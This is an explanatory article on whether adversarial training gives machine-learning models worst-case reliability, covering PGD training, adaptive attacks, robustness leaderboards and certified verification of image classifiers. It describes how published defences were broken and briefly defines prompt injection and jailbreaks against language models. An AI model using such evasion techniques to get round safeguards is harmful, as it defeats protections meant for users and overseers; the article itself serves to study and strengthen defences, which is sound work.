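# Has adversarial training delivered worst-case reliability in any field of machine learning?

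## What are adversarial training and worst-case reliability?

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models harder to fool. A search algorithm or a group of people looks for inputs on which the current model does badly. The developers train the model on those inputs, then repeat the process with the improved model. Researchers have used the method on image classifiers, malware detectors, spam filters, game-playing programs, learned controllers and language models that refuse dangerous requests. Worst-case reliability is a much stronger property. A model has it if it fails on no input in some stated set. Has adversarial training delivered that in any of these fields, or has it only made known attacks harder and led attackers to try others?

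A low average failure rate does not establish worst-case reliability. Developers can estimate the average by testing a few hundred or a few thousand random inputs and counting the mistakes, but a random sample contains very little information about the worst input. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) show in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that if a system fails on one random input in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, so developers cannot use those tests to distinguish it from a system that never fails. Mądry and Kolter, in *Adversarial Robustness*, compare the harmful change to an image to a needle in a haystack, but an attacker can search for that change instead of drawing inputs at random.

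Some researchers doubt that the worst case is the right thing to measure. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness for Free*, argue that many applications only need the risk to stay below an acceptable threshold, and they measure how often a model's answer stays the same when its input is changed at random. That seems right when the changes come from weather or sensor noise, but much less so when someone chooses the input to make the model fail. In their benchmark of 222 models, adversarial training mostly improved reliability under random changes more than methods designed for that purpose did. So adversarial training can be worth using even where it hasn't been shown to provide worst-case reliability.

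### Threat models, attack surfaces and adaptive attacks

Worst-case reliability applies to a stated set of inputs, so somebody has to define that set. An attacker without limits could rewrite the model's parameters, or swap a picture of a cat for a picture of a dog. A threat model therefore specifies what the attacker may change, what the attacker knows and what resources the attacker may use. Carlini and colleagues add the attacker's goal, and they argue that without a threat model nobody can properly refute a claim of robustness. For images, the usual limit is that no pixel may change by more than a small amount, written ε. A size limit makes little sense for malware, because the attacker may change the program a great deal as long as it still does its damage.

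Researchers mostly follow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which the defender assumes that the attacker knows everything about how the defence works except for any small, replaceable secret, such as a key. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) argue that every threat model should grant the attacker at least the network's architecture, its training algorithm and the ability to query it. They add that a defence has not increased robustness if it only raises the time needed to find a failure from one second to ten.

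A system's attack surface is all the ways an attacker can make it fail, and it is wider than any one threat model. Lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, place attacks at three stages: poisoned data during training, altered inputs during use, and theft of the model or of private data after release. Systems that generate text can be attacked in more ways. According to the OECD, the taxonomy that Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) published as *Adversarial Machine Learning* for the US standards agency NIST extends to supply-chain attacks, misuse and prompt injection. In a prompt injection, an outsider places instructions in material that a language model reads, and the model follows them. A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to provide help that its developers trained it to refuse. Adversarial training usually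 addresses only altered inputs, and often only some kinds of alteration.

Within a threat model, the meaningful test of a defence is an adaptive attack, which is designed or optimised against that particular defence. Carlini and colleagues consider tests with off-the-shelf attacks to be of very limited use. Most attacks on neural networks follow the gradient, which shows how the model's error changes as the input changes. Some defences distort the gradient without removing the failures, an effect known as gradient masking. The standard attack then fails to find them, but an attacker who knows about the masking can recover a usable direction by querying the model or by choosing a different measure of error.

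### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the expected loss small, where the loss L is a number measuring how wrong the model's output is. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an adversary inside that objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

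The pair (x, y) is an input with its correct label, δ is a change to the input, and S is the set of changes that the threat model allows. The inner maximum is the largest loss that an allowed change can cause on a given input. Training chooses the parameters that minimize the expected value of this largest loss over the data. The tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* points out that the attacker moves second and knows the parameters, because the maximum is inside the minimum.

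The formula takes the worst case around each input and then averages over inputs, so its value can be moderate even if the network fails completely on some of them. Mądry and colleagues base the guarantee on a value close to zero, because if the loss is small for all allowed changes, no allowed attack fools the network.

Training can't try every possible change to an input, so it needs a search method. The usual one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which, despite its name, changes the input to increase the loss. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses typical settings for small colour images, with a limit ε of 8/255 of the colour range and ten steps of 2/255 each.

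1. Add a random change within the limit to the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. Its sign shows, for each pixel, whether a brighter or a darker value would increase the loss.
3. Move every pixel by one step in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Check each pixel against the original image, and pull any that has moved further than ε back to the limit. This is the "projection".
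5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the steps run out.

The developers then adjust the parameters to lower the loss on the image the search found, and go on to the next batch. When testing a finished model, they often restart the search from many random points and keep the worst result. Danskin's theorem justifies training on the image the search found, but it assumes that the search found the exact maximum and that the functions involved are smooth. Deep networks satisfy neither condition, but the procedure works in practice anyway. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that a ten-step attack makes each training iteration take about nine times as much compute.

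PGD developed from the fast gradient sign method, an attack that needs less computation because it takes a single step of full size ε. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used this method to show why training needs to search for harmful changes. An ordinary network for handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of images altered by the method. Training on randomly altered images made little difference, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. Training on images altered by the method reduced the error rate to 17.9%. The effects of random changes to many pixels tend to cancel out, whereas the attack chooses changes whose effects add up.

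### Lower and upper bounds on the worst case

A search returns some bad input, and a worse one may exist. The loss at the input it found is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case loss. A guarantee needs a bound from the other side:

$$L_{\text{found by attack}}\ \le\ L_{\text{true worst case}}\ \le\ L_{\text{proved ceiling}}$$

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) sorts training methods by which side of this inequality they lower. Adversarial training lowers the left-hand side, and certified training lowers the right. The true worst-case loss can't exceed the right-hand side, so lowering that side limits it. Lowering the left-hand side gives no such guarantee, because the loss may fall only where the attack searches. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues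 (2018) describe the attack as a surrogate objective and warn that models may optimise the surrogate instead of the true worst-case loss. They used gradient-free optimisation methods as attacks and cut the accuracy of several published defences to near zero.

A classifier small enough to check by hand shows both sides of the inequality. It multiplies two input numbers by the weights 2 and −1, adds the results to get a score, and outputs "yes" if the score is above zero. The input (1, 0.5) scores 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5. An attacker may change each number by at most e. Lowering the first number by e reduces the score by 2e, and raising the second by e reduces it by another e, so the attacker can reduce the score by at most 3e. If e is 0.4, the lowest possible score is 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3, which proves that no allowed change can flip the answer. If e is 0.6, the attacker can change the input to (0.4,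 1.1), which scores −0.3 and flips the answer.

Neither a failed attack nor a failed proof settles whether an input is safe. At e = 0.6, an attacker who changes only the first number lowers the score to 0.3 and reports no failure, although one exists. A sloppy proof might treat both weights as having size 2 and so allow for a drop of 4e. At e = 0.4 that drop is 1.6, and the proof cannot certify an input that is in fact safe.

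The worst case is just as easy to calculate exactly for any linear model. The score can fall by at most e times the sum of the absolute weights. This sum grows with the number of inputs, which is why tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large effect. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s. It erred on 1.6% of ordinary test images and on 99% once they altered each pixel by up to 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the worst direction. For a linear model, the one-step attack finds the exact worst case, so adversarial training optimises the true worst-case loss on the training inputs. That loss may still be large, because a linear model cannot keep its output constant around each training point and still give different points different outputs.

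Deep networks have no comparably simple formula. Many are built from units that pass on a positive signal and replace a negative one with zero. While no unit switches between these two states, the network is linear and the sum of absolute weights would still work. But each pattern of states has its own weights, *n* units allow up to 2ⁿ patterns, and the allowed changes to one image may produce many of them. Goodfellow and colleagues had hypothesized that networks are close enough to linear for this switching to matter little. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this hypothesis and found that an image and its attacked version produce different patterns, with more switching along the direction of the attack than along a random one.

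Mądry and colleagues had some evidence that PGD comes close to the maximum loss. For several test images, they restarted the search from 100,000 random points, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but conceded that isolated, much worse points might exist. In the 2017 abstract of *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, they described a guarantee against "any adversary". They changed this in the conference version to "a well-defined class of adversaries", which is more defensible. In their own tests, a more thorough search lowered one digit classifier's accuracy from 93.2%, against 40 steps of PGD from one starting point, to 89.3%, against 100 steps from twenty.

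A verifier provides the proved ceiling. It is a program that either proves a property for every input in a set, finds a counterexample, or stops without an answer. Complete verifiers compute the exact answer, but the problem is NP-hard, and their running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Incomplete verifiers replace the network's possible outputs with a larger, simpler region and check that region. In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2017) trained networks to keep the loss small over such a region. On new inputs, their method detects every harmful change within the limit but also flags some harmless inputs.

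The gap between the two bounds can be narrow or wide. In the tutorial chapter, a digit classifier trained using a proved upper bound had an error rate of 7.79% under PGD, and the proof guaranteed at most 9.67%, so its true worst-case error on those test images lies between those figures. A PGD-trained classifier had an error rate of only 2.8% under attack, but the same proof technique could not rule out an error rate of 100%. The second classifier may still be robust, but the attack and the proof technique are not enough to tell.

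### Three grades of success

Claims that adversarial training "worked" vary widely in strength, so it helps to sort them by what would prove each one false.

A proof over a stated set is the strongest grade. It is usually measured by certified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which a verifier proved that no allowed change makes the model err. If the proof is correct, no future attack within the threat model can lower that figure. But Carlini and colleagues note that such proofs generally cover specific examples and imply nothing about others, unlike proofs about cryptographic algorithms. A proof also applies to the finished model, regardless of how it was trained. An adversarially trained network that a verifier then certifies belongs in this grade, but the proof doesn't show how much the adversarial training contributed.

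Measured robustness means that strong adaptive attacks within the threat model rarely succeeded. Researchers report it as robust accuracy, the share of test inputs on which the attacks they tried found no failure, or as an attack success rate, which may count attempts or target behaviours depending on the source. Robust accuracy can only overstate true robustness, by an amount that depends on the attacks used. Bartoldson and colleagues report that AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks, typically gives accuracies about 1% below those from their 40-step PGD test. For games, the corresponding measure is exploitability, which is how much the best possible opponent gains against a fixed strategy compared with the value of the game. Any opponent that researchers train gives only a lower bound on exploitability.

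Resistance to attacks already seen is the weakest grade of reliability, and the easiest to mistake for measured robustness. Carlini and colleagues warn that testing a model with the attack used to train it is likely to overestimate robustness, even if that attack was the strongest known before training, because the model has adapted to it. Goodfellow and colleagues' drop in error rate from 89.4% to 17.9% shows only this kind of resistance, since they used the same one-step method to alter both the training and the test images. When Mądry and colleagues later trained networks against that method with a large ε, the networks overfitted to the narrow range of changes it produces and had no robustness to PGD.

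## How robust did adversarial training make image classifiers?

Adversarial training has made image classifiers much harder to fool, but attacks still often succeed. Most of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, with 10,000 images for testing. In the usual threat model, an attacker can change each pixel by at most 8/255 of the colour range, which people rarely notice. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, an ordinary network gets 94.78% of the unaltered test images right and none of the attacked ones. The best adversarially trained network gets 73.71% of the attacked images right, so it still fails on more than one in four.

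### PGD training and its rivals

Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that changes too small to see can make a network misclassify an image it had classified correctly. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues responded by training networks on images altered by one-step attacks. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues replaced the single step with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several steps. On CIFAR-10, they trained a network against seven steps of PGD. It correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered images and 45.8% of images altered by twenty steps. The same kind of network reached 95.2% on unaltered images after ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues called the robustness "still far from satisfactory", but thought that robust networks might be "within current reach".

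"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" found that larger networks gained more from adversarial training. A very small digit classifier trained against PGD attacks gave the same answer for every image, although the same network had been accurate after ordinary training. As networks grew, they fitted the attacked images better, which gave researchers a reason to try larger ones.

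Most rival defences did much worse. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, examined nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 whose designers all claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on spoiling the gradient that attacks follow. Some of these put the image through a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding. The researchers kept that step when they ran the network, but used a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient. Other defences altered the image at random before classifying it, so the researchers averaged the gradient over many random draws. One random defence had kept 32.8% accuracy under the strongest attack its designers tried, and they had dismissed a more thorough attack as computationally "impossible". The researchers carried out such an attack, and accuracy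 fell to 0%. Under the researchers' attacks, six of the seven defences had accuracy of 9% or lower, and the seventh had 55%.

The remaining two defences were forms of adversarial training, and the attacks did not reduce the accuracy of either below what its designers had claimed. PGD training kept 47% accuracy. After years of stronger attacks, RobustBench now lists Mądry and colleagues' network at 44.04%, less than two points below their own figure. That is a good record for a defence in this field, as the same leaderboard lists four defences from 2019 and 2020 at 1.35% or less.

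### Why the search has to run during training

The second surviving defence, cascade adversarial training, was much less robust than PGD training. Its designers trained one network, used an iterative method to create attacks on it, and added these images to the training data for a second network. To save computation, they used only one-step attacks while training the second network. It classified 16% of attacked images correctly when each pixel could change by up to 0.015 of the colour range, about half the usual limit. PGD training scored over 70% at the same 0.015 limit.

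This is probably because a harmful change is tailored to one set of parameters. When training adjusts the parameters to handle that change, the network becomes vulnerable to different ones. A search inside the training loop can find these because it runs again on the updated network, whereas a precomputed image stays the same. Mądry and colleagues' tests support this explanation. Seven steps of PGD computed on their robust network lowered its accuracy to 50.0%, while the same attack computed on an independently trained copy lowered it only to 64.2%. Attacks computed on an ordinary network left it at 86.0%, barely below its accuracy on unaltered images, so the robust network would have had little to learn from them. Still, cascade training differed from PGD training in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of precomputing.

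Adversarial training can fail when the search it uses to find attacks is weak. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023), Robey, Latorre and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against the one-step attack, recomputed for every batch. By the end of training, it correctly classified 75.43% of unaltered images but 94.22% of images altered by that attack, even though an attack should make images harder to classify. Mădry and colleagues had seen the same effect and attributed it to the narrow range of changes that a single step produces, which a network can learn to recognise. Robey and Latorre's network had 0.00% accuracy against APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

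One of the seven broken defences failed for a similar reason. It encoded each pixel value as a row of zeros and ones, and its designers trained the network against an attack they had built for that encoding. They reported 80% accuracy, but the network had adapted to their weaker attack. A better one reduced accuracy to 30%, well below what PGD training achieves without any encoding.

### What scale added

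Bartoldson and colleagues tested how much adversarial training improves with more computation, and they still hold the CIFAR-10 record for accuracy under attack. Their best network trained on 500 million samples, with one real image for every seven synthetic ones. The synthetic images came from a pool of 300 million that generative models had produced in the style of CIFAR-10. The network classified 73.71% of images correctly under AutoAttack, about three points above the previous record. It classified 93.68% of unaltered images correctly, compared with nearly 100% for the best ordinary networks.

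AutoAttack combines two versions of APGD, a search for the smallest change that flips the network's answer, and an attack that only queries the network, without using gradients.

To predict what further scaling would bring, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on datasets of 5 million to 100 million images. They then fitted a formula for the loss under attack:

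$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, and E is the loss that remains however large both become. E and the other constants come from the fit. In the full version of the formula, B and E depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones. The remaining loss was 0.56 for images from one of the paper's best generators and 0.48 for hypothetical perfect images. A loss of 0.48 corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%.

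The formula suggested that the previous record holders had trained too large a network on too few images. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation on a network less than a third of the size and gained about one point. But they also estimated that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024, while their record network needed a little over 10²¹. That estimate extrapolates across nearly nine orders of magnitude, too far to establish where performance would level off, and it assumes that nobody improves the training algorithm. Still, it makes it unlikely that anyone will solve the problem just by scaling up the present method.

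### Attacked images that people misread

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that people would also misclassify some of the attacked images that fooled their best network. They showed all 2,629 of these images to three members of their team and to GPT-4, a language model that can read images. The people classified about 64% of them correctly, and every participant who also classified the unaltered versions did much better on those. If people classified all the other attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%, almost exactly the level at which the scaling formula flattens out.

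This is the basis for the estimate that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their labels. By a stricter count, 727 images were invalid, or about 7% of the test set. The team counted an image as valid if two of the four participants named the original class, or if one did so with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid images, the attack had produced what looked like an object of the wrong class, and most of the participants made the same mistake as the network.

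The study was small, and its participants were the researchers. It probably also overstates how much better people are than networks, because the attack targeted the network and nobody searched for changes that would fool the participants. Even so, it shows a flaw in the threat model. Changes within the 8/255 limit are supposed to keep the correct answer the same, but for some small, blurry photographs they don't, so no classifier could score 100% on such a test except by luck.

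However, bad labels explain only part of the shortfall. Removing the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, which still leaves 1,902 images that the participants could recognise but the network got wrong.

### How far to trust the leaderboards

RobustBench ranks networks by the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced, which may be lower than the AutoAttack figure. This difference affects the top places. MeanSparse, a 2024 method, adds an operation to a trained network that suppresses small variations in its internal signals. Adding it to the network of Bartoldson and colleagues raised the AutoAttack figure to 75.28%, but adaptive attacks using a smooth approximation of the operation lowered accuracy to 73.10%. The same happened with two other networks, one for CIFAR-10 and one on a RobustBench list for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

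| Network and dataset | AutoAttack, without MeanSparse | AutoAttack, with MeanSparse | Adaptive attack, with MeanSparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases the apparent gain disappeared, and the network was slightly worse than before the addition. AutoAttack is a good test for plain adversarially trained networks, whose scores have barely changed under other attacks. It is less reliable for networks with an extra component that interferes with the gradient, a problem already seen on a larger scale in 2018.

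The correction also affects how to read the results for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in a thousand classes. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a MeanSparse network as the leader among RobustBench's ImageNet entries, with 62.12% robust accuracy and 78.80% accuracy on unaltered images. The attacker may change each pixel by at most 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 limit. Since 62.12% is an AutoAttack figure, an adaptive attack might well lower it by a point or more. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reported a higher AutoAttack figure, 71.0%, for a network with a billion parameters trained on a billion images. Scale therefore helps on ImageNet too, but the network still fails on more than a quarter of the images under attack.

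Progress on these benchmarks has slowed, or research has moved elsewhere. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by about 30 percentage points from Mądry and colleagues' network to Bartoldson and colleagues', but in July 2026 Bunzel found no RobustBench entry newer than 2024.

Robust networks also make more mistakes when nobody attacks them. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks in Bunzel's comparison average 93.65% accuracy on unaltered images, while the best ordinary network reaches 99.50%. Some of this gap arises because robustness researchers have not always used the better network designs. When Bunzel compared robust networks only with ordinary networks of the same design, the average accuracy loss was 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points on ImageNet. A company that rarely faces attacks might reasonably decide that the added robustness isn't worth the lost accuracy.

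### Changes outside the training limit

All these figures assume that the attacker stays within an ℓ∞ limit, which caps the change to each pixel value. Two common alternatives are ℓ2, which caps the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, and ℓ1, which caps the sum of the absolute changes. Robustness under one limit does not imply robustness under another.

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Changing every number by 8/255 produces an ℓ2 distance of

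$$\frac{8}{255}\times\sqrt{3072}\approx 1.74,$$

more than three times the usual ℓ2 limit of 0.5. But an attacker with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 could use all of it on a single number and change it by half the colour range, about sixteen times as much as the ℓ∞ limit allows. Each limit permits changes that the other forbids.

Rotations and stickers usually exceed both limits. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees moves edges across pixels, so many pixel values change a lot even though a person sees the same object. A sticker replaces part of the picture. PGD with an 8/255 limit never produces such images, so robust accuracy under that limit doesn't show how well a classifier handles them.

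Some robustness carries over to other norms, though Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described it as limited. Wang's results suggest that it grows with scale. Among networks trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, Wang's beat the best earlier ones by about 14 points under ℓ2 attacks and about 13 points under ℓ1 attacks. The choice of network also matters. Singh, Croce and Hein, in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, found that the design most robust to the attacks used in training was not the most robust to other kinds.

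Adversarial training usually also makes image classifiers more robust to random changes, but Zhang and colleagues found that training for random changes does not make them comparably robust to an attacker.

Robustness also declines when the attacker makes larger changes of the same kind, and attackers outside a benchmark have no reason to stay within the limit the defender chose. PGD training kept over 70% accuracy at a limit of 0.015 but 47% at about twice that. The digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained with a limit of 0.3 lost accuracy sharply once attacks went slightly past that limit.

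### The loss and the error come apart

Robey and colleagues identified a flaw in the usual training objective that exists even within the limit. The classification error, which is the quantity that matters, is 1 if the network picks the wrong class and 0 if it picks the right one. Because it jumps between these two values, it has no useful gradient, so developers use a smooth substitute, or surrogate. This is usually the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. With suitable scaling, this loss is never smaller than the classification error.

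For the defender this works well, because pushing down an upper bound limits the error beneath it. The attacker has the opposite task, and raising an upper bound need not raise the error at all. Suppose a network chooses among ten classes, and the attacker compares two possible changes to an image:

- The first change leaves the correct class with a probability of 0.11, one wrong class with 0.09, and the other eight with 0.10 each. The network is very unsure but still picks the correct class. The loss is −ln 0.11 ≈ 2.21.
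- The second change gives the correct class 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51. The network is now wrong. The loss is −ln 0.49 ≈ 0.71.

An attack that maximises the loss selects the first change, which does no harm, and misses the second, so the developers train the network on the wrong image. Robey and colleagues conclude that training against such attacks does not guarantee any improvement in worst-case error, even if the search finds the exact maximum of the loss.

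This does not contradict the guarantee of Mądry and colleagues, which concerns a loss close to zero. If the highest loss over all allowed changes to an image is below ln 2, or about 0.69, the correct class always has a probability above one half and no allowed attack can succeed. For images whose worst-case loss is higher, reducing the loss may leave the error unchanged. On CIFAR-10, this applies to at least the quarter of test images on which the best network still fails.

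Robey and colleagues propose giving the two sides different objectives. The defender still minimises the cross-entropy loss. The attacker instead maximises the margin, which is the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct one:

$$M_j(x+\delta)=f_j(x+\delta)-f_y(x+\delta)$$

Here f gives the network's score for each class, y is the correct class and j is a wrong one. A positive margin means the network has made a mistake. The attacker runs a separate search for each wrong class and keeps the change with the largest margin. In the example, the first change has a negative margin and the second a positive one, so this attacker picks the harmful change.

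As an attack, the method came within 0.17 points of AutoAttack on nine leading CIFAR-10 networks, using thirty steps and one starting point where AutoAttack used a hundred steps and five restarts. As a training method, it nearly eliminated robust overfitting, in which robustness to new images peaks and then declines as training continues. When a network was trained with ordinary PGD, its accuracy against a 40-step PGD attack fell from 45.91% at its best to 39.45% at the end of training. With the new objective, it fell only from 45.22% to 45.00%.

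However, the best networks from the two methods were about equally robust. When both methods used ten steps in training, robust accuracy under APGD was 44.36% for PGD and 44.32% for the new objective. Correcting the objective made training more stable but didn't make the best network harder to fool, so the surrogate loss is probably not the main reason robust accuracy remains low. The correction doesn't provide a guarantee in practice either. If the largest margin over every wrong class and every allowed change is zero or less, no allowed change fools the network on that image. But the attacker searches for that maximum by following gradients, and on a deep network the search can miss it.

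## Can an adversarially trained image classifier be proved robust?

An adversarially trained image classifier can sometimes be proved robust, but the known cases involve small networks or very small changes to the image. A verifier calculates limits on what a network can output under any allowed change, so it can't miss a harmful change the way an attack can. For most networks trained only on attacks, these limits are too wide to prove anything. Researchers get many more proofs when they also train the network to be easy to verify, but on CIFAR-10 this makes it less accurate.

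### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation is the simplest way to calculate such limits. It starts with the range of values that each pixel may take and works out a range for every unit in the network, one layer at a time. Melis and colleagues describe each range by its midpoint μ and its radius r, which is half its width. A layer with weights W and constants b produces the new values

$$\mu_{\text{new}}=W\mu+b,\qquad r_{\text{new}}=|W|\,r.$$

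The verifier passes the midpoint through the layer like any input and multiplies the radius by the absolute weights, |W|, as in the worst case for a linear model. Where units replace negative signals with zero, it does the same to both ends of the range. If the correct class's lowest possible score after the last layer is higher than the highest possible score of every wrong class, no allowed change can alter the answer.

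The ranges always contain the true outputs, but they may be much too wide. Suppose a network has one input x, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Two units each output x, and the final output y is their difference plus 0.1, so y is always 0.1. The range for each unit has midpoint 0.5 and radius 0.1. For y, the midpoint is 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.1, but the radii add up to 0.2, so the calculated range runs from −0.1 to 0.3. The verifier therefore can't prove that y is positive, because its calculation allows for one unit being at 0.4 while the other is at 0.6, even though the two are always equal.

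These errors compound from layer to layer. The last layer in the example doubled the radius. If seven layers in a row did the same, a radius of 2/255 would grow to about 1, which is the whole colour range.

### Branch-and-bound

A verifier can tighten its bounds by dividing the problem into cases. Halving the range of x gives a range for y of 0 to 0.2 in each half, which doesn't prove that y is above zero. Dividing the range of x into four equal pieces gives a range for y of 0.05 to 0.15 in each, which proves that y is above zero.

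Halving the range of all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image would create 2³⁰⁷² cases, so verifiers for image networks usually split on units instead. If a unit's input may be negative or positive, the verifier handles the two cases separately, because the unit is linear within each and needs no approximation. The verifier sets aside any case that its bounds settle and splits another unit in the rest. This procedure, called branch-and-bound, eventually produces a proof or a counterexample, but the number of cases can double with every split.

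Tighter bounds reduce the number of splits. The verifier α,β-CROWN expresses its bounds as linear formulas in the input instead of plain numbers. In the example, the formulas for the two units are both x, so they cancel and give y = 0.1 exactly. A unit that may switch between its two states still needs an approximation. If its input s lies between −1 and 1, the verifier can use the line (s + 1)/2 as an upper bound on its output, but at s = 0 this bound is 0.5 and the true output is 0.

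Such approximations treat each unit separately and so miss some of the dependencies between units. Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, capture some of these dependencies by also bounding the products of selected pairs of units. These bounds take longer to compute, so they apply them only to wrong classes that faster bounds could not rule out. On one digit classifier, this cut average verification time by up to 86.30% compared with their slowest method, with no loss of certified accuracy.

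No refinement of this kind is likely to make verification fast for every network, because the problem is NP-hard. A benchmark that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* helps explain why. It is based on 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of logical conditions, each involving three variables. The benchmark turns each list into a network with one input per variable, ranging from 0 for false to 1 for true. One output reaches 1 only if all the conditions hold, and another is positive whenever an input is neither 0 nor 1. A verifier that can tell whether any input makes the first output at least 1 while keeping the second at zero or below has therefore also solved the 3-SAT problem.

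Nobody knows an algorithm that solves every 3-SAT problem in polynomial time, so nobody knows one that solves every verification problem that fast either. But this limit concerns the hardest cases. Four tools in the competition solved all 100 benchmark networks, which had between 2 and 100 variables.

### Training for proofs with AD-CERT

Melis and colleagues tested whether adversarially trained networks can be verified. They took a seven-layer network trained with PGD on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 2/255. It classified 72.41% of the test images correctly under AutoAttack, but they could not verify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The same happened with their adversarially trained networks in four other settings.

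The network may still be robust on most of the images that survived AutoAttack, because a failed proof does not show that an input is unsafe. Ten images are also too few to show that proofs are never possible. If a quarter of the images could be proved robust, ten failures in a row would still occur about 6% of the time.

The researchers then used the network as a "teacher" for a second network of the same design, the "student". Their method, AD-CERT, trains the student with the loss

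$$L=(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x)\,\|\,S(x_{\text{adv}})\big)+\alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}.$$

The first term uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, to measure how much the teacher's class probabilities T for the unaltered image differ from the student's probabilities S for a version that PGD has altered to attack the student. The second term is the loss the student would have if its scores were as bad as the interval bounds allow. The number α sets the balance between the two terms. Melis and colleagues used 0.01 for a limit of 2/255 and 0.5 for 8/255.

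| Dataset and limit | Network | Unaltered images | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, 0.3 | Teacher | 99.43% | 93.83% | none of 10 tried |
| MNIST digits, 0.3 | Student | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | none of 10 tried |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Student | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | none of 10 tried |
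| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

For handwritten digits, making the student provably robust reduced its accuracy very little, and its certified accuracy was slightly higher than the teacher's accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the verifier proved the student robust on nearly two thirds of the test images, but its accuracy on unaltered images fell by more than nine points. At 8/255, accuracy on unaltered images fell by almost twenty points, and the student misclassified 46% of them.

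A better verifier could raise the student's certified accuracy only slightly. At 8/255, the student's accuracy under AutoAttack was less than one percentage point above its certified accuracy, so it fails on almost all the images that were not certified. The low certified accuracy is mostly due to the network that interval training produces. This is probably because interval training penalises units whose effects cancel, as in the example above, and a network may need such combinations to classify photographs well.

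Adversarial training contributed to the proofs, mainly at the smaller limit. In the same comparison, a network trained on interval bounds alone had a certified accuracy of 55.99% at 2/255, about nine points below AD-CERT. At 8/255 the difference was about half a point. Replacing the adversarially trained teacher with an ordinarily trained one also made little difference at 8/255, lowering certified accuracy from 35.85% to 35.37%.

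Researchers have repeatedly found that training on bounds tighter than intervals gives worse results. Melis and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that tighter bounds make the training objective less smooth and harder to optimise. Giving the interval term too little weight also hurts certified accuracy. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, reducing this weight, α, raised certified accuracy up to a point and then made it collapse.

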